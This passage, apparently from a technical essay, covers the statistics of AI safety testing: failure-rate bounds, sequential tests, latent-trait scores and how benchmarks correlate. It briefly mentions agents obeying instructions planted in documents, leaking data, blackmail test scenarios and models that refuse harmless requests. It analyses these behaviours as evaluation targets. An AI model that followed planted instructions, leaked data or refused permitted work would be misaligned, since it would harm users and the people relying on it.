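Only the last column does not depend on the amount of testing, but τ is hard to estimate. With 20 trials per configuration, most of the observed spread is noise, and about a quarter of the time the formula would give a τ² of zero or less, making the index infinite or undefined. The tester should report an interval along with the index. τ also depends on which configurations the tester chose.

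The factor of 3 in the formula comes from the normal distribution, which fits poorly near 100%. Under a normal distribution, an index of 1.0 means that 0.135% of configurations fall below the limit. In this example, the share under the fitted beta distribution is about 1%, which converts to an index of 0.78. Calculating the share from the beta distribution and converting it to an index is safer than using the formula.

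*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a beta model of this kind to share information between related task types, such as two kinds of programming problem. The estimate for a type with few test results draws on results from the other types, while the estimate for a type with many depends mostly on its own. In the example above, a configuration that passed 10 trials out of 10 would get an estimated pass rate of 96.4%, not 100%. The paper also repeats the calculation over a range of starting assumptions and reports the highest and lowest estimates, because experts seldom know enough to justify a single choice.

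### What it costs to prove a low failure rate

For single episodes, the tester can convert the any-failure rate to an index, as with the office agent. This index does not grow with the sample, but proving that it is high takes a great deal of testing. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below q, the tester needs enough clean episodes to bring this chance down to 5%:

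$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

| Index to prove | Highest failure rate | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 2/3 | 2.3% | 131 | 207 |
| 1 | 0.135% | about 2,220 | about 3,510 |
| 4/3 | 0.0032% | about 94,600 | about 150,000 |
| 5/3 | 0.00003% | about 10 million | about 17 million |

Factories can report indices of 4/3 after measuring about a hundred parts because a diameter shows how far a part is from the limit, not just whether it is acceptable. The engineer estimates the mean and standard deviation, assumes a normal distribution, and extrapolates to failures that nobody has observed. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a model came to failing. If a model passes 125 out of 125 episodes, the number of units ISO prefers, the tester can claim an index of only 0.66.

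A judge's graded harmfulness score would give a rough measure of distance from failure. But extrapolating from it to rare, serious failures would require some reason to think they lie on the same curve as ordinary episodes. When a planted instruction takes over an agent, for example, the failure may be unrelated to the small variations in the agent's everyday answers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) approaches the same problem through likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict a result. Suppose a system causes harm on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and 520 prompts produce no harm. The result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. To reach a ratio of τ (here a chosen threshold, not a standard deviation),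 the tester needs about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}$$

clean prompts, where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate divided by p. A ratio of 1 to 20 would take about 6,000 prompts. The rarer the harm, the less a clean test of a given size shows.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A model whose failure rate is half the tolerated 0.135% has only a 22% chance of completing 2,220 episodes without a failure. For true rates around half the limit, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers the testing of AI systems under specified operating conditions, recommends fixing in advance the chances of wrongly accepting a bad system and wrongly rejecting a good one. Keeping these to at most 5% and 20% requires about 14,400 episodes for an index of 1, with up to 12 failures allowed.

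### Exact and sequential tests

The general form of this calculation is the exact one-sided binomial test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, develop it for claims that a model cannot do something dangerous more than a small share of the time. The tester sets a threshold $p_0$ and counts k unwanted results in n independent trials. The test then asks how likely it would be to see k or fewer if the true rate were exactly $p_0$:

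$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{n!}{i!\,(n-i)!}\; p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

If P is at most 5%, the tester can conclude that the true failure rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 5% and 200 episodes, four failures give P = 2.6%, but five give 6.2%. The observed pass rate therefore has to be at least 98% to show that the true pass rate is above 95%. A model with a true failure rate of 2% would meet this requirement only 63% of the time.

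Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their methods to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support the claim that a dangerous capability was absent. These evaluations could easily have missed the capability if it was present.

A sequential test can save some of the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The usual version is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. To distinguish an unacceptable failure rate of 5% from a good one of 2%, with the same 5% and 20% error chances as before, the tester proceeds as follows:

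1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each pass, multiply the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. After each failure, multiply it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.
3. Stop and accept the system if the score reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16.
4. Stop and reject it if the score falls to 0.20/0.95, or 0.21.

A system with no failures passes after 90 episodes, and each failure adds about 30 to the number of successful episodes it needs. By Wald's approximation, a system with a 2% failure rate takes about 157 episodes on average, compared with 234 for a fixed-size test with the same error chances. A system with a 5% failure rate takes about 82. The saving of a third in the first case is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's result of up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Much larger savings are unlikely, since *agent-risk* (2026), a study of how to assess changes to AI agents, finds that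 tests of this type approach its lower bounds on the number of episodes as the permitted error chances shrink.

The tester has to choose the stopping rule beforehand. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every episode and stops at the first favourable result will approve bad systems more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids this with an upper bound that holds throughout the test with high probability, so testing can stop whenever the bound drops below a threshold. The bound covers only the chance of a new kind of failure, so it is a useful addition to an index but cannot replace it. If a model fails 10% of the time in one familiar way, the chance of a new kind of failure could be close to zero while the overall failure rate is still 10%.

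### Testing several requirements

With ten separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false claim of safety can reach 50%, and is 40% if the tests are independent and every true rate is exactly at its threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of ten tests must reach the 0.5% level. This raises the number of clean episodes needed to prove an index of 1 on each evaluation from about 2,220 to about 3,920. (In the multivariate indices, the Bonferroni method divides the tolerated failures instead.)

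The Simes correction sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i times 5%, divided by the number of tests. If all ten P values are 4%, none meets the Bonferroni limit of 0.5%, but the tenth meets the Simes limit of 5%. By itself, this result shows only that at least one of the ten rates is below its threshold, which is too weak to approve a system. The correction also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

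If a system must pass every test to be released, the tester doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests to prevent false approvals. A system that is unsafe on any one evaluation would have to pass that test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good systems will often fail. If a good system has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% would require about a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes many more episodes.

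Matched episodes require much less testing than separate suites. If each episode actually tests all ten requirements, about 2,220 clean episodes are enough to show that the any-failure rate is below 0.135%. With ten separate suites, the tester would need about 2,220 clean episodes in each, or 22,200 altogether, because the any-failure rate could be as high as the sum of the ten individual failure rates.

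Wu and colleagues give a formula for the similar saving that is possible when environments overlap. To estimate the failure rates in m environments to within ε, with at most a chance δ of a larger error, their method needs a number of cases proportional to

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The method draws cases from one pool and weights each result by how typical the case is of each environment. V measures how poorly the best possible pool represents the environment it fits worst. It is zero if the m environments are identical and m − 1 if they have no cases in common, so 1 + V is roughly the effective number of different environments. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

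### Repeated prompts and repeated use

All these numbers refer to independent episodes, so a tester cannot reach 2,220 by running 22 prompts about a hundred times each. The formula for the equivalent number of independent judges also applies to repeated runs. If the results of runs on one prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs provide about as much information as two independent episodes. In an Anthropic report that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues review, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error to account for this correlation.

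Repeated runs still help find prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row but less than a 1% chance of passing a hundred. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, first with three runs per prompt and then with up to a hundred. With the additional runs, the share of prompts with no failures dropped for every model.

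Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly identical scores in the short test, 0.978 and 0.989. In the longer test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that short tests miss large differences in reliability, but the number of runs can't explain most of the gap between the two tests, because three runs per prompt should give the same average as a hundred, apart from sampling error. The short test gave half marks to answers that neither refused nor caused harm, and on that scale the longer test's scores would be about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's score would still be ten points lower than in the short test, which is about six times the likely sampling error, so the two tests were probably run or scored differently in some other way.

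The index also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. When only harmful answers are counted, GPT-OSS has a failure rate of 1.3% and its index rises from 0.47 to 0.75, while Gemma has a failure rate of 5.4% and its index rises from 0.29 to 0.54.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate how many failures to expect in use. A failure rate of 1.3% gives about 1,300 harmful answers per 100,000 queries, if the queries resemble the test prompts, which came from risk categories. Expected failures grow with use, however good the index is. With an index of 1, the chance of no failures is 87% over 100 independent episodes but only 26% over 1,000. With an index of 4/3, the chance is 97% over 1,000 episodes and 4% over 100,000.

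Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as this chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. Their simplest version starts from a beta distribution with parameters α and β and updates it after C successes in N tests. The expected reliability is

$$\frac{B(\alpha + C + n,\ \beta + N - C)}{B(\alpha + C,\ \beta + N - C)}$$

where B is the beta function. If the tester starts with every failure rate equally likely (α = β = 1) and sees no failures, this simplifies to

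$$\frac{N+1}{N+n+1}$$

After 2,220 clean tests, the chance that the next 2,220 episodes are also clean is therefore only about 50%. The chance stays at 95% or higher only for about the next 117 episodes. A product with millions of users would exceed that almost immediately, so no practical number of clean tests before release could establish that it will never fail.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also calculated how likely four models were to answer a run of coding and reading questions correctly. The chance was roughly 80% to 87% for a single question and fell sharply towards zero over longer runs. The questions tested accuracy, not safety, and the calculation assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. It excludes agents that keep a memory or carry out long chains of dependent tasks, since one error can lead to others.

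Even with fresh sessions, failures may be unevenly spread among users. Suppose the model never fails on the tasks of half the users, and fails 2% of the time on the tasks of the other half. The overall failure rate is 1%, and 57% of users would complete 100 tasks without a failure, compared with 37% if every user had that 1% rate. All the failures would fall on the second group, whose members would average two each.

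Repeated attempts are more dangerous when an attacker needs only one success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore bounds the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a fixed number of attempts. If 2,220 independent test attempts at a harmful task all fail, the tester can claim that a single attempt succeeds at most 0.135% of the time. An attacker with 100 independent attempts could still have a 13% chance of success.

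## Do safety evaluations measure one thing that a single score could express?

Besides building a capability index, another way to get one number from many tests is to assume that a single unobserved quantity explains a model's results on all of them, and to estimate that quantity. The estimate, called a latent trait score, is usually calculated with item response theory, the method from educational testing that Jo and Wilson applied to AI benchmarks. A latent trait score would work well for a set of safety evaluations if models had a general tendency to behave safely. Several groups of researchers tested whether they do in 2026, and most of their evidence is against it.

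### How a latent trait score works

The most common version for pass-or-fail results is the two-parameter model. The probability that a model passes an item is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the model's latent trait and a and b describe the item. The difficulty b is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. A blatant request for help with a burglary might have a difficulty of −2, and a well-disguised one a difficulty of 1.

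The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates models on either side of that point. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with θ = 1 passes 88% of the time and one with θ = −1 passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so passing or failing the item is much weaker evidence of which model is better. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination.

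A computer program estimates all these quantities together from a table with one row per model and one column per item. Unlike raw pass rates, the resulting scores can be comparable even between models tested on different items.

Latent scores also spread out models near the top of a test. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model separately to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models had pass rates above 0.95, but their latent scores ran from 1.19 to 6.06. The raw failure rates of the models at the two ends, 4.3% and 0.1%, already differ by a factor of 43, so the latent scores add less than their range suggests. On a test of 1,000 items, the better model's position also depends on a single failure. On all six benchmarks, the latent scores ranked the models almost exactly as the pass rates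 did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

Latent trait scores have some drawbacks for release decisions that pass rates don't. The scores are relative to the models in the sample, so a model that scores 2 is typically about two standard deviations above the average model but may still be unsafe.

The weighting is also unrelated to harm. For a fixed set of items, a model's results affect θ only through the sum of the discriminations of the items it passed, so an item with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as one with 0.5. If leaking medical files correlated only weakly with models' behavior on the other items, the leak items would have low discriminations and little influence on the score, however serious the leaks were.

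Analysts also usually discard items on which every model gets the same result, because these cannot help rank the models. That would include items that every model fails, the ones a safety tester would most want to know about.

### Why one score is plausible for model capability

The best-known latent score for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It estimates how capable a model is and, despite its name, is not a capability index in the quality-control sense.

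Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It treats each whole benchmark roughly as the two-parameter model treats an item:

1. Collect the available scores. The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations.
2. Assume that each score equals $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope.
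3. Find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores.
4. Fix the scale, since adding the same amount to every C and D would change nothing. The paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on this scale, and GPT-4 has 1.60. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4. The published index uses a different scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

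A single score is reasonable for capability benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the tests covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank the 2025 models above the 2019 ones.

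The ordering does not seem to depend much on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to a separate collection of results from AI agents, and its ranking of 74 models broadly agreed with Epoch's.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark but worse on GeoBench, which involves more than text. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These departures from the common pattern are fairly modest, so the single score remains useful.

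*Frontier Lag* reports that the index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across all the settings tested. That is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but it would be dangerous in a safety score because it would leave out the settings in which the model misbehaves.

### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure a common trait. They collected responses from up to 192 models to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, how it handles sensitive health questions, and whether it is truthful.

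They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight latent scores. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. Factor analysis estimates a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the scores.

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Poor (RMSEA 0.32) |
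| 2 | 69% | Below the usual standard (CFI 0.88) |
| 3 | 77% | Acceptable on one measure (CFI 0.97) |

RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by the factors are from the observed ones, and analysts usually want it below 0.06. CFI compares the fit with that of a model in which nothing is correlated, and should be above 0.95. RMSEA improved with each added factor but never reached 0.06, which is a known problem when there are only a few tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two factors and less sure about the third. When they analysed all the items at once instead of the eight scores, two factors were best by one criterion, but predictions for unseen models improved noticeably with each added factor up to three.

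They named the factors after the benchmarks most closely related to each:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

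The last column shows that the three groups of benchmarks coincide with three ways of scoring, so the scoring methods may account for part of the structure. Some of the groupings are also odd if the factors reflect only behaviour. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it is grouped with truthfulness, and AdvBench, another test of refusing harmful requests, is grouped with health questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated concepts.

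A single score is better supported for refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two range from −0.67 to −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones that look harmful.

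Many of the 134 models are close relatives, such as successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so they provide less evidence than 134 independent models would. But even if they provided only as much as 30 independent models, an approximate 95% interval for the weaker correlation would still be below zero, from −0.83 to −0.41.

A correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, so some models are much better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Because the correlation is across models, it also doesn't show what happens within a single model's episodes.

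### The model that refuses everything

A single trait could produce negative correlations between safety tests if models with more of it refused more harmful requests and answered fewer harmless ones. Negative correlations alone therefore do not prove that the tests measure several traits. But that single trait would be strictness, and a very strict model is not necessarily a good one.

In a hypothetical suite, five tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and one measures whether it answers harmless requests. One model refuses every request. Another refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones.

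| | Refuses everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five refusal tests | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average of the six tests | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Average with the last test reversed | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Average of the two kinds of test | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The plain average ranks a useless model slightly above the selective one because the suite has five tests of one behaviour and one of the other. Weighting the two behaviours equally puts the selective model well ahead.

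Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in two ways, once with the original scores and once with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, so that refusing a harmless request counted as a success. The reversal raised the mean correlation between the tests from −0.18 to 0.78. When they estimated each average's ranking of models from only 25 items, the rank correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96 with the reversal. The reversed average measures strictness precisely and consistently, but it is a poor measure of safety because it rewards refusing harmless requests.

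A latent trait score fitted to all the items would have the same flaw. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed only one trait in their item-level analysis, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had average loadings of 0.92 and 0.90, while OR-Bench-Hard had −0.64. A loading shows how closely a test follows the trait and in which direction. On that scale, refusing a harmless request raises a model's score, so the model that refuses everything would score near the top.

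A capability index avoids the problem by giving each test its own limit. Suppose a model must refuse at least 75% of harmful requests and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. The selective model uses 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of the failures allowed on harmful requests and half of those allowed on harmless ones. By the one-sided form of Chen's index, applied to a single configuration, it scores 1/0.8, or 1.25. The model that refuses everything fails to answer five times as many harmless requests as allowed, so it scores 0.2.

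### Benchmarks that share a name

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that tests of the same subject often disagree. This is a problem for the compromise of grouping tests by subject and giving each subject its own score, which requires those tests to agree.

The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of model capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators intended to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models' scores were too close together and four on which scores depended on answer format, which left 48. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same model capability, such as reasoning, ranked models similarly. Benchmarks labelled with refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label.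 The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues also checked individual items. They hid a fifth of the results for a pair of benchmarks and predicted them once with a single latent trait for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure.

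| Pair of benchmarks | Mean gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same concept, model capability | 0.012 |
| Same concept, safety | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are all small, but larger for safety. The last gain probably reflects the opposition between the two behaviours as much as a need for two traits, because in this kind of model a higher level of a trait always means a higher chance of passing.

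The testing method sometimes affected results more than the subject did. Results for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more similar than results for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests.

Desai and colleagues measured this with a regression across pairs of benchmarks. When they distinguished three scoring formats, sharing a format raised the predicted correlation by 0.275 and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. When they distinguished only between language-model judges and everything else, sharing a format raised it by 0.526 and sharing a concept had no effect. A suite scored entirely by language models could therefore appear to measure a single trait partly because of how the judges react to each model's style. This also makes it more plausible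 that scoring explains the three factors reported by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

Some tests may not measure what they are supposed to. In one question from BBQ, a common test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues note that developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias.

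Weak agreement between tests is not always a fault, however. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Doctors use it because each sign matters, not because all five reflect one trait. A capability index for safety evaluations would be a combination of this kind, so it would need sensible limits, but its tests would not have to agree. If there were a strong common trait, a good result on nine evaluations would be some evidence about a tenth that nobody had run. When tests of the same concept barely agree, the tester cannot infer one result from another and has to run every test that matters.

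### Three tests of agents

The disagreement extends to agents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared three benchmarks on the same 18 models. R-Judge gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent will carry out. In this selection from their results, 1 is safest:

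| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of all 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising safe records. It may have done well on AgentHarm because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Wang and colleagues expected the rankings to differ, because the benchmarks test different behaviour. A developer who chose a model by one of these scores might get one that does poorly on another.

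Among 18 models, the correlation between recognising safe records and safety on AgentHarm was +0.02. Wang and colleagues' first results, from seven models, had given a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that were careful about harmful tasks were also too suspicious of harmless behaviour. Seven models are far too few to support that conclusion, and an approximate 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance alone would produce.

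Even 18 models are too few to settle the question. The interval for the second correlation is roughly −0.45 to +0.48, and the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much larger sample of chatbots, so it may well be real for chatbots but either absent or undetected in these tests of agents.

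Wang and colleagues also found that a model could get a respectable headline score on R-Judge without judging anything. The benchmark uses F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of records that are unsafe, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model that was best at recognising safe records, o3-mini, scored only 0.702.

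The constant answer and the model that refuses everything both score well because the scoring gives too little weight to the kind of mistake each one makes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing. A tester can check any proposed index for this weakness by calculating the score of a system that always behaves the same way.

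### Why one benchmark can still have a single factor

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They used MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm, and collected ten responses to each prompt from 61 model configurations. The largest common factor was 7.37 times as strong as the next largest, and by a common rule of thumb, a ratio above 3 indicates a single dominant factor.

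This result is compatible with the others because MultiJail tests only one kind of behaviour. Every prompt is harmful, refusing is always right, and the same language model judges every response. A model that refuses help with theft will probably refuse help with weapons too, but that doesn't show it is safe in other ways. The correlation of 0.89 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is evidence of the same tendency to refuse. The additional factors appeared when they included other behaviour and other ways of scoring. Zhang and colleagues found only that the refusal of harmful requests is one-dimensional, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on their test.

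The sample is also less varied than it appears, because the 61 configurations are only 16 models from five families, run with different randomness settings. Shared judging errors are less of a worry, since the judge and human raters agreed on whether a response was safe for at least 93% of sampled responses.

On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Noise may be partly responsible, because they collected one response per prompt there instead of ten. In their simulation of data with exactly one factor, the largest component accounted for 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. Noise of this kind is less likely to explain why one factor fit poorly in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, where each latent score is based on at least 200 items.

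A latent trait score for refusing harmful requests is therefore defensible. A tester could use it as one part of a wider assessment, with a separate limit on how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Do safety scores just restate model capability?

Another possible common factor is model capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argued that many safety benchmarks largely measure capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in performance as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues found that, across 14 capability benchmarks, one component explained 71% of the variance among chat models, compared with the 47% that one factor explained in the later study of safety. The statistical methods differ slightly, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They used this component to score each model's capability, then calculated how those scores correlated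 with safety results.

The table shows some of their figures for chat models alongside those of Wang and colleagues. A positive correlation means more capable models did better on the safety test.

| Safety test | Correlation with model capability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.83 | Ren and colleagues |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | +0.80 | Ren and colleagues |
| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.37 to +0.24, by type of harm | Ren and colleagues |
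| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −0.73 | Ren and colleagues |
| WMDP (lack of knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.86 to −0.87 | Ren and colleagues |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.71 | Wang and colleagues |
| R-Judge, safe records recognised | +0.16 | Wang and colleagues |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models), +0.34 (41 models) | Wang and colleagues |
| Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models), −0.16 (40 models) | Wang and colleagues |

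The charge that safety tests measure capability seems fair for tests that depend on knowledge or reasoning. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to model capability than to one another. A single latent trait predicted the results of an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark about as well as it predicted those of two capability benchmarks. Researchers also classify some tests differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark, while Desai and colleagues count it as a knowledge benchmark.

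This criticism is much weaker for tests of what a model tends to do. In the table, model capability has little consistent relation to refusing direct harmful requests or to resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers could have similar scores on two knowledge tests but different safety scores. They caution that knowledge tests may miss the skills an agent needs, so some of the differences in safety scores could still come from capability.

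Any average of these scores is hard to interpret because some rise with model capability and others fall. ETHICS and WMDP scores are both closely tied to capability, but in opposite directions. Averaging them would cancel much of that shared relationship, and the result might hardly change as models became better at moral questions and more knowledgeable about weapons. An average of ETHICS and TruthfulQA would probably rise with each larger model even if the developer did no safety work.

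Someone deciding whether to release a model may not care why it meets a safety requirement. Ren and colleagues regard a strong positive correlation between a safety benchmark and model capability as good news, because the safety problem may largely disappear as models improve. The cause matters more to someone who wants to know whether safety research is working. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

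A correlation between a safety evaluation and model capability is worth reporting only if the sample of models is large and varied. Across Wang and colleagues' first nine models, scores for recognising safe records on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a standard knowledge test, which would have made recognising safe records look like a pure measure of capability. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

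## What happens to the index when deployment conditions change?

A factory keeps its process in statistical control so that past results predict future ones, but an AI developer has much less control over what users bring to the system. Suppose a company installs the office agent from the running example in a department that receives a lot of outside mail. Hard episodes, such as documents with planted instructions, were 5% of the test but are 30% of the department's work. The agent behaves exactly as before on each kind of episode, but its any-failure rate rises from 4.9% to 21.1% and its index falls from 0.55 to 0.27.

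| Share of hard episodes | Any failure | All three failures | Index | Correlation between leaks and permission breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.12% | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 11.4% | 0.36% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 21.1% | 0.72% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 66.4% | 2.4% | −0.14 | 0 |

A stable correlation matrix does not show that an index is still valid, and someone who watched only the correlation in this example would miss the change. The two failures are correlated because some episodes are hard on both requirements and others are easy on both. As hard episodes become more common, the correlation rises slightly and then falls, reaching zero when every episode is hard, even though two-thirds of episodes then fail.

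### Which part of the calculation has changed?

Divide the episodes into kinds, and let $w_k$ be the share of episodes that are of kind k and $q_k$ the any-failure rate within that kind. Failures of kind k then make up $w_k q_k$ of all episodes, and adding them up gives the overall rate:

$$q = \sum_k w_k\, q_k$$

Different changes break different parts of this formula.

| Change | What it breaks | Example for the office agent | Remedy |
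|---|---|---|---|
| A different case mix | The shares $w_k$ | More post comes from outside | Recalculate with the new shares |
| Different behaviour on the same kind of case | Some of the rates $q_k$ | Staff word their requests differently | Test under the new conditions |
| A changed system | Potentially every $q_k$ | The developer updates the model, its tools or its instructions | Repeat the test |
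| Users who seek out failures | The shares, which now follow the failure rates | An outsider writes documents to make the agent leak data | Use the highest rate, not the average |
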